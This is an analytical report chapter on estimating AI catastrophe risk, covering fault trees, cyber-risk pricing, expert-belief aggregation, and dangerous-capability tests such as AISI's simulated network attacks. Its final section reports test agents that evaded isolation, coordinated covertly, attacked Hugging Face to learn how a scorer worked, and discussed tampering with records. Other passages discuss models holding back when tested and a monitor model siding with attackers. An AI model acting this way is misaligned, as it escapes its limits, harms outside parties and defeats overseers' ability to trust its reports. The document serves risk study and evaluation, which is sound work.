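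The same difficulty appears in their own wording. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people cannot contain the finished system, but their next sentence explains that both failures are necessary. If each safeguard independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 19% under the "or" reading and 1% if both must fail.

Each event in Barrett and Baum's tree is either true or false, with no probability attached, and they say that rigorous numbers would require much more research. But they argue that standard methods suit the problem, because a disaster caused by superintelligence would involve people, technology and chains of events, as other technological disasters do. This is a good argument for drawing the diagram, which shows where each safeguard would act. Boards that review risky research could stop someone from building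 a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities would help mainly if the system improved slowly enough for people to keep up.

There is less reason to expect reliable probabilities from a fault tree for AI catastrophe. Unlike a pump, an AI system may try to defeat the safeguards around it, and one that could trick its guards into releasing it could probably also hide its unsafe goals from the people testing it. Several conditions might therefore hold together for the same reason, and multiplying their separate probabilities would make the catastrophe look too unlikely. The tree's structure already rests on judgement, and nearly every probability would too. The tree covers extinction, but its top event is the broader "major global catastrophe", which Barrett and Baum leave undefined except to say that humanity's loss of control would not by itself count as one. They also leave out people who use AI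 to kill and the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the engineering approach differently, starting from the AI system instead of the disaster. As Jackson and colleagues describe the framework, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to act on, and the areas of life it could affect. They consider how it might do harm through competence or incompetence. They then trace pathways forwards from the system's features to harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. This ought to reveal hazards that a team would miss by starting with a few familiar scenarios, as RAND's did.

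Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk in a band rather than give an exact probability, write down their assumptions and collect the results in a report card. Bands make sense when nobody can tell a 40% chance from a 46% chance, but they are difficult to add up. If "low" means anything below 1%, ten separate low risks could together come to almost nothing or to nearly 10%. Assessors still use their judgement to choose the band, guided by standard descriptions of each level. If they could describe a pathway to extinction, they could follow it to the end, but they would have no more evidence about its final steps than anyone else.

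### Pricing an AI-assisted cyberattack

Analysts are in a better position if they choose a harm that already happens. Criminals attack computer networks all the time, and companies can estimate their losses with a method called FAIR, which combines how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. FAIR was designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. To estimate how much damage AI adds, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, developed a six-step method, which Jackson and colleagues describe.

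The analysts first choose a scenario by deciding who attacks, what they attack and how. An example might be a gang that sends fake emails to hospital staff in order to lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom. In a companion study of cyberattacks, the researchers divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The expected damage in a year is roughly

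damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The next task is to use past attacks to estimate a baseline, which is the damage attackers do without AI. Suppose 100 gangs make ten attempts each a year, and every attempt has to pass three steps, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%. One attempt in 100 succeeds, so there are ten successful attacks a year. If each causes $1 million in damage, the baseline is $10 million a year.

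The analysts then look at how well an AI model does on tests of hacking skill. The cyber study used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts have to convert the scores into probabilities for the hospital attack. They might be asked how often the gang would pass the second step with help from a model that can solve a given share of the test problems. The researchers have also tried using language models as the experts. Suppose the experts conclude that AI would increase the number of gangs to 150 and the attempts to 20 each, and raise the chance of passing the second step from 20% to 30%. The expected damage becomes $45 million, which is 4.5 times what it was before, even though none of the individual estimates more than doubled.

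Experts will be unsure of these figures and will disagree about them, so for each probability the analysts fit a curve called a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and is wider the more the experts disagree. A computer draws a value from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a range of yearly losses instead of a single figure. Defenders can also use the model to see which steps are hardest for attackers, and so where a little extra protection would help most. The cyber study found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack it examined, but for different reasons. In some cases attackers became more capable, in others they could attack more often, and in others more people were able to attack.

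Estimating real attacks from test scores is the step that depends most on judgement. Jackson and colleagues say that tests are better at showing whether an ability exists than how likely or harmful its use would be. Using language models as experts saves time, but models trained on similar text may agree without being right. A baseline of attacks made without AI will also become harder to establish as attackers quietly adopt it, since the usual databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI was involved. Researchers may eventually have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks with and without AI.

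SaferAI's method can estimate the money lost to a familiar kind of crime, and it could cover deadly attacks if there were comparable data about them. It can't be extended to extinction in the same way, because it multiplies a baseline drawn from past attacks, and no past cyberattack has wiped out humanity. The baseline would be zero, and so would the estimate, unless experts guessed the baseline as well as the increase.

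### When one ability helps at every step

Most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

Ignoring the relations can change the answer enormously. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the whole attack has about a 0.1% chance. But suppose the 50% reflects doubt about a single question, whether the AI system can find unknown flaws in software. If it can, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it can't, each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is

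0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%.

A *Bayesian network* can represent connections like this. Each uncertain question is a point in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. In the example, an arrow would run from the ability to find flaws to each of the ten steps. Analysts can also use the network to calculate how new evidence changes the other probabilities. If a test raises the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 80%, the chance that the attack succeeds rises from 17% to 28%.

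Krystal Jackson and others have proposed a network of this kind for AI-enabled cyber threats. It includes the defenders' protections as well as the attackers' abilities, and it calculates the probability that a threat crosses a stated threshold, which could lead to an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's method gives more detail about how a particular attack works, but the network is better at showing how one new ability could make many attacks easier at once.

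The network also requires more estimates from experts. A point with three yes-or-no causes needs a table with eight rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Where data are scarce, experts have to fill in most of the rows. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so it is hard to show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement about which structure suits which kind of AI risk. Their group includes people who helped develop the network, SaferAI's method and Wisakanto's framework, so they were partly assessing their own work.

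Someone could add a point labelled "extinction" to a Bayesian network, and the network would produce a probability for it, but the table for that point would contain only opinions. A careful model of cyberattacks could still inform the earlier part of a pathway to extinction, for instance by estimating how easily an AI system could obtain computing power its owners had not given it.

### Writing the disaster, then pricing it

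An analyst can draw a tree or a network only for harms that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues, who describe AI as a case of deep ambiguity, want to make thinking of new harms a regular job. In their model, an unimagined catastrophe can become an imagined one, and either can become an observed one, but these changes can't be reversed. They call their approach "dark speculation", and its purpose is to imagine as many catastrophes as possible before they happen.

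Terrorism insurance provides a precedent, because a US federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks devised by officials. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and a light wind carries radioactive caesium across the north-east of the city. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for property damage, business interruption and injured workers, even though no such attack has happened anywhere.

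Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI. One team writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often such a catastrophe might happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running total, publishes it, and asks for another scenario. Separating the teams matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, like Critch and Tsimerman's robot with its bag of cash. Underwriters who did not write the story have less reason to defend it and can say that it is almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to calm some fears and raise new ones.

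They borrow the basic formula for the total loss from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), or X(t) = Σ Zᵢ for i = 1 to N(t)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, *Zᵢ* is the cost of each one, and *X*(*t*) is their total cost. In the simplest case, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, so the expected loss is λξ a year. A catastrophe that happens on average once in 50 years and costs $10 billion adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss.

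Analysts who look only at past events will usually miss that $200 million. If they have a 30% chance of thinking of the catastrophe anyway, their estimate is on average $140 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues use this kind of calculation to show the value of speculation, but the calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Suppose the true figure is $20 million and the underwriters say $200 million. Analysts who notice the risk 30% of the time would then include $60 million on average, which is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues discuss overanxious estimates and rely on sceptical underwriters to correct them. But underwriters normally learn from insurance claims, and there are none for a catastrophe that has only been imagined.

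The terrorism programme doesn't resolve this, because it mainly asks insurers how much the Atlanta bomb would cost, not how likely it is. It is therefore a precedent for estimating the size of a loss (ξ), but for advanced AI, people disagree at least as much about the likelihood (λ) as about the size.

Another problem is how detailed the stories should be. Carpenter and colleagues favour detailed stories because they make costs easier to estimate and show where someone could intervene. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. They suggest that a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt the authorities to check laboratories before the attack. But an attack at one particular station at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening. For its price to be useful, the story has to represent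 a whole class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks are similar enough. If the classes overlap, the agency will count some attacks twice.

The estimate leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of imagined events could even make analysts overconfident about the events missing from it. They also acknowledge that they model catastrophes as independent, whereas attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. They suggest keeping some of the imagined scenarios secret because a hostile AI system might choose a harm that people had not prepared for.

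The loss formula is poorly suited to extinction. It adds up events that can happen repeatedly, while humanity can go extinct only once. An analyst can easily fix this by calculating the chance that the event has happened by year *t*, which is 1 − e^(−λt) for a yearly rate of λ. A rate of one in 1,000 a year, for example, gives a chance of about 1% over ten years. Justifying that rate or putting a price on the loss is much harder. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite. If an analyst enters an infinite loss for extinction, any rate above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so an implausible scenario counts as much as a plausible one. They warn against regulating on that basis. Their process is more useful for catastrophes that insurers would survive, and it could help with extinction mainly by suggesting pathways for other specialists to test.

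### Keeping ignorance separate

Lohn wants experts to say how much evidence they have for a catastrophe, how much they have against it, and how much they do not know, rather than build up the risk from its parts. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In his example, a witness, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies 80% Belief that Mustard did it. It does not justify 20% Belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness can accuse a guilty man. The remaining 20% is ignorance, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

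Lohn writes each expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die with one visible star, two visible blanks and three hidden faces, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is 1/6, and its Plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. Lohn obtains the probability from the visible faces alone:

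p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

The player's three defensible answers therefore address different questions: how strongly the evidence supports a star, how far it leaves a star possible, and how likely a star is if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

A single probability can hide the same differences between experts. Both of these triplets give a probability of 25%:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
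|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second knows almost nothing, and a quarter of the little evidence available happens to point towards catastrophe. More research could easily change the second expert's answer.

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who began with median probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they did not know. Lohn does not think they had the same Belief, since their stated reasons suggest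 that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled this.

His formula for converting a triplet into a probability is less convincing than the triplets. It assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the available evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead would make the second expert's probability about 50%, not 25%. The formula also gives misleading results when all the evidence is on one side. An expert with the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] is mostly ignorant, but the formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0), which is 100%. Reporting the three numbers as they are is safer.

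Triplets are useful when an argument may be flawed. Ord and colleagues' formula requires a guess at the risk if the argument is wrong. With a triplet, we can instead assign the probability that the argument is wrong to ignorance. For the argument that implied a 95% chance of extinction and had a 30% chance of being flawed, the triplet is [0.665, 0.035, 0.3], so Belief is 66.5% and Plausibility is 96.5%. The formula's answer was about 70%, but a different guess could move it anywhere between those two values.

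### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.2, 0, 0.8], while another has no evidence for it and a good deal against it, [0, 0.5, 0.5]. *Dempster's rule*, a common way to combine them, multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second:

- catastrophe: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, where the first expert has evidence and the second is ignorant
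- no catastrophe: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, where the first is ignorant and the second has evidence
- ignorance: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, where both are ignorant
- conflict: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, where their evidence points in opposite directions

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.9, which gives about [0.11, 0.44, 0.44]. Lohn doesn't commit himself to this rule and sets out two others alongside it. *Yager's rule* adds the conflict to ignorance, on the view that experts who contradict each other may not know as much as they think. *Logarithmic pooling* is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. With two equally trusted experts, it takes the square root of the product of each pair of matching entries and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The three methods combine the two experts like this:

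| Method | Catastrophe (Belief) | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Yager's rule | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two methods nearly agree because there is little conflict. Pooling discards everything the experts knew, because each entered a zero where the other had evidence, and any number multiplied by zero is zero. Lohn's own example of pooling has no zeros and produces a sensible compromise.

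The experts' independence matters more than the choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules, because both rules treat each expert as a source of new evidence. If ten experts each hold [0.1, 0, 0.9], their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That might be reasonable if each expert had discovered something different, but if they had all read the same essay, either rule would count it ten times. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about a community with shared reading is therefore more serious for these rules than for a median, which would stay at 10%.

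The result also depends on what experts mean by the confidence they don't assign to a catastrophe. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be one. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, it gives 4%. Lohn recommends still asking experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

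The answers would still be judgements, from people with more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that different rules can give such different results. But his method can be applied to extinction unchanged, since it needs neither a list of pathways nor a price for the loss. It can be applied just as easily to an attack by a hostile alien fleet. With no evidence either way, the triplet is [0, 0, 1] and the Plausibility of an attack is 100%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures for AI may encourage governments to act more aggressively. But a high Plausibility alone shows only that there is not much evidence against a claim. When Belief is also close to zero, the figures are a better reason to collect evidence than to be alarmed.

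## Can tests of dangerous capabilities stand in for a known pathway?

Researchers who don't know how AI would cause extinction can still test what existing AI systems can do. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a system can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through laboratory work with viruses. Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the approach in 2023. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they separated tests of what a system can do from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully.

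Testing for dangerous capabilities is attractive when the pathway is unknown, because many pathways need the same abilities. An AI system that started a war or spread a disease would probably have to get around the people trying to stop it, obtain computing power and keep its computers running. Testers can look for those abilities without deciding which disaster is most likely. If every pathway needs a certain ability, the chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance that some system has it. Someone who accepts RAND's requirement that the system keep going without human maintainers, and is 99% sure that no system will manage this within ten years, must put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in that time at 1% or less.

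Testers still need some idea of the pathways to choose which abilities to test. If no one had thought that AI might help with a virus, no one would test for it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story where nobody intends to kill, robots displace people by doing ordinary work well, and those robots might show no skill at hacking or virology. The tests are better suited to attacks and escapes than to a gradual loss of human power.

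### From a test score to actual harm

A worrying score is several inferences away from a death. When the danger comes from people using an AI system, there are four of them:

| Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| From test score to real ability | The test leaves out what makes the real task hard, or the system does worse on the test than it could |
| From real ability to uplift | Users can't get the help they need from the system, or could have managed without it |
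| From uplift to attempted harm | Nobody who has the system wants to do the harm |
| From attempted harm to harm done | Defenders stop the attack, or it goes wrong |

*Uplift* is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools. If the system acts on its own, uplift no longer applies, and the risk depends on the system's own tendencies instead of a user's wishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that completing a task in a test is weak evidence of when a system would attempt it or how reliably it would succeed.

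People in other fields have improved their tests by comparing the results with what happened later. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how a US database of medical device incidents showed that some devices failed more often for patients of certain races. Health officials then issued guidance on who should take part in pre-sale trials. Nobody can correct a test for extinction in this way, but researchers can check some of the earlier inferences by experiment.

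### Novices in a laboratory

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on written biology tests, including answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. These tests don't measure whether a beginner could do the experiment with a model's help.

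For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to have access to the internet but no AI. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

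Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. If AI had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the effect, because so few people finished.

Individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. To make better use of the small numbers, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. They chose this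 analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The AI group got further even where few people finished. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, which involves choosing and joining pieces of DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

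*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another study from the same month, found much more uplift when novices worked at a computer. Novices with AI answered over 17% of the problems correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet, so their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high. The two groups scored about the same on one test, which required long answers about virology. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison between them is loose. But it fits the idea that much of the help AI gives on a computer doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

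Hong and colleagues' trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and a better model might not make mistakes such as giving wrong DNA sequences. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Any careful trial with people in a laboratory will have this problem. Finding out whether the 1.4 figure would now be higher would require another trial with current models.

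Developers have had to make decisions without such trials. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. ("Who decides what counts as dangerous?" covers how companies choose their danger levels.) That result partly reflects the limits of the tests. Hong and colleagues studied 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks and still could not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances.

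Even a large uplift would concern only the beginning of one pathway, and would leave the attacker with RAND's problem of reaching isolated communities.

### A simulated company network

Computer attacks are easier to test because an AI system can carry out the whole attack itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

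No AI model had completed it before April 2026. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three out of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for both, with a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) also reports how far the best models had got.

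| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks out of 10 | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 | not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not given |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| July–August | The two most reliable models | 6 and 7 | 28.5, for the leading US models |

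With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Luck could therefore explain the rise from three successes to six, but it could hardly explain the change over the whole period, from no model completing the attack to at least five doing so.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more than the scores of seven. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can remove the safeguards from such models and nobody can recall the copies. This affects the third inference in the chain, because more people who want to do harm will have the ability. A 10% success rate also offers little protection. Someone who tried ten similar networks, with a 10% chance at each, would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one.

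Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure that a route to the database exists. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

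The security company Irregular removed some of these advantages when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It solved none of the challenges in the top category and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular did the work with OpenAI. In one case, the testers had switched off a layer of protection that browsers normally have.

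Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 30% of the medium ones, but 39% of the hard ones. People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail, so it is risky to assume that a model that fails at one task must also fail at a "harder" one.

None of these tests comes close to a takeover. The simulation ends when the attacker gets the data, whereas in a takeover a system would have to keep control of stolen computers for months while their owners tried to get them back.

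### What a failed test can hide

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people say it measures. When a model completes the simulated attack, the testers know that it can do at least that. Failure is harder to interpret. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack a power plant. A month later, the newer version completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

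AISI has the same difficulty with models that stop partway through "The Last Ones". A model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to follow a long plan. Better software to keep the model on track might fix the second problem. A tester who hasn't tried this has *under-elicited* the model, meaning that the test has not brought out everything the model can do.

Spending more money on a test can also bring out more ability. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the more tokens testers allow, the longer a model can keep trying. AISI allowed 100 million in each attempt at the simulated attack and found that the best models were still improving when they reached the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses results from the same simulation to study how scores depend on the token limit. With Claude Opus 4.6, a full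 attempt cost about $85. A government trying to break into a network could spend thousands of times as much, so the tests don't show what the same model could do for a rich attacker.

How a model is tested can also change the result. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the question format. Testing a model on its own can mislead about how safe it will be as an agent, when other software lets it use tools and act over many steps. For a similar reason, Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools.

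More worryingly, the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Running more tests averages out chance errors, but it doesn't help if the model recognises every test and holds back each time, because all the results then underestimate its abilities.

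Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a system does in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it proves to be in the world. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* summarises them, the causes include tests that are too narrow, differences between test conditions and real ones, and contamination, which means that the model saw the test questions during training. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while holding back makes it look less capable. Testers therefore can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin to every score. ("What research must come before standards and benchmarks?" discusses how to repair the tests themselves.)

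### When the tests become too easy

Many researchers summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

A time horizon can't be much longer than the longest task in the test. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks, partly because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what the models can do, which AISI accepts so that it can compare models.

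METR, which measures time horizons on software tasks, has reached a similar limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that the strongest agents had already exceeded two full working days.

Longer tasks would help for a while. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either estimate implied. If the best model has a time horizon of one hour and the longest task takes 12 hours, models would match the longest task in about 29 months at the slower rate and 17 months at the faster one.

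The new tasks also need human completion times for comparison. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. To time a 1,000-hour task, it would have to employ an expert for about six months, then employ others to check whether the first was unusually slow.

A test that every strong model passes can't distinguish a system slightly above the test's ceiling from one far above it. This limit matters more for extinction than for ordinary crime. A bank may only need to know that a model can break into a weakly defended network, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems far beyond human ability.

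### Agents that attacked a real company

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability caused the kind of harm such tests are meant to warn about. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, using tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

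Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym problems are unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed, and agents given these problems looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers within hours, but expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers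 they had and received full marks.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

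People had described the general danger before the incident, and even a sceptic like Timothy B. Lee expected an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point. According to SuanNi, METR had already reported, in a study of risks at the leading companies, that agents often cheat to raise their scores and exploit gaps in monitoring, and that they can secretly start small operations of their own. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The individual parts were known before July, but a scenario in which hundreds of agents join forces against a particular company to fool an imaginary scorer is much more specific. A reader in June might well have found it as far-fetched as Critch and Tsimerman's robot with its bag of cash. Even one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and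 described what had been surprising about it.

A general list of pathways would have been most useful here. An entry such as "Agents under test may attack outside systems in order to score well" would have been enough to justify stronger barriers around the test, without anyone having to guess the target. But the ExploitGym score wouldn't have revealed the danger, since it measures only how well agents break into the programs they are told to attack. People learned about the agents' tendencies by reading their messages and reasoning.

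The incident also shows two weaknesses of testing that the simulated network does not. Most tests measure one agent at a time, but Wijk and colleagues think these agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Testers also have to switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that block hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not assess whether the filters would have prevented the attack.

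The attack is also relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's conflict premise. The agents' goal was trivial, to get a passing mark, but they treated a company's security as an obstacle to it. This supports the idea that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but not the idea that the harm will extend to everyone's death. None of the agents' reported reasoning was about killing people. When they discussed tampering with their own records, the reasoning investigators saw was about fooling the scorer, not humans.

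The incident suggests that correction may not last. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 4 July, when the agents' traffic caused an outage. It paused a number of tests, dealt with the weakness it had found, deleted the agents' messages and let testing restart on 7 July. By the next day the new agents were communicating again. The attack itself was short. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators identified by investigators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. The agents therefore failed RAND's requirement that a system keep going without people, though nobody knows how much the defenders contributed to that failure.

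*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Asking one AI system to watch another may not be enough either. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. It made mistakes that took them some time to find, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view.

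Their investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details from the published account, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They also agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about extinction would most want to know. A later test could put similar agents in a sealed network and give them a goal they could reach only by appearing to endanger people. It would be alarming if the agents went ahead, but if they refused, the testers would still have to find out whether the agents had realised that the people were not real.

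## Who decides what counts as dangerous?

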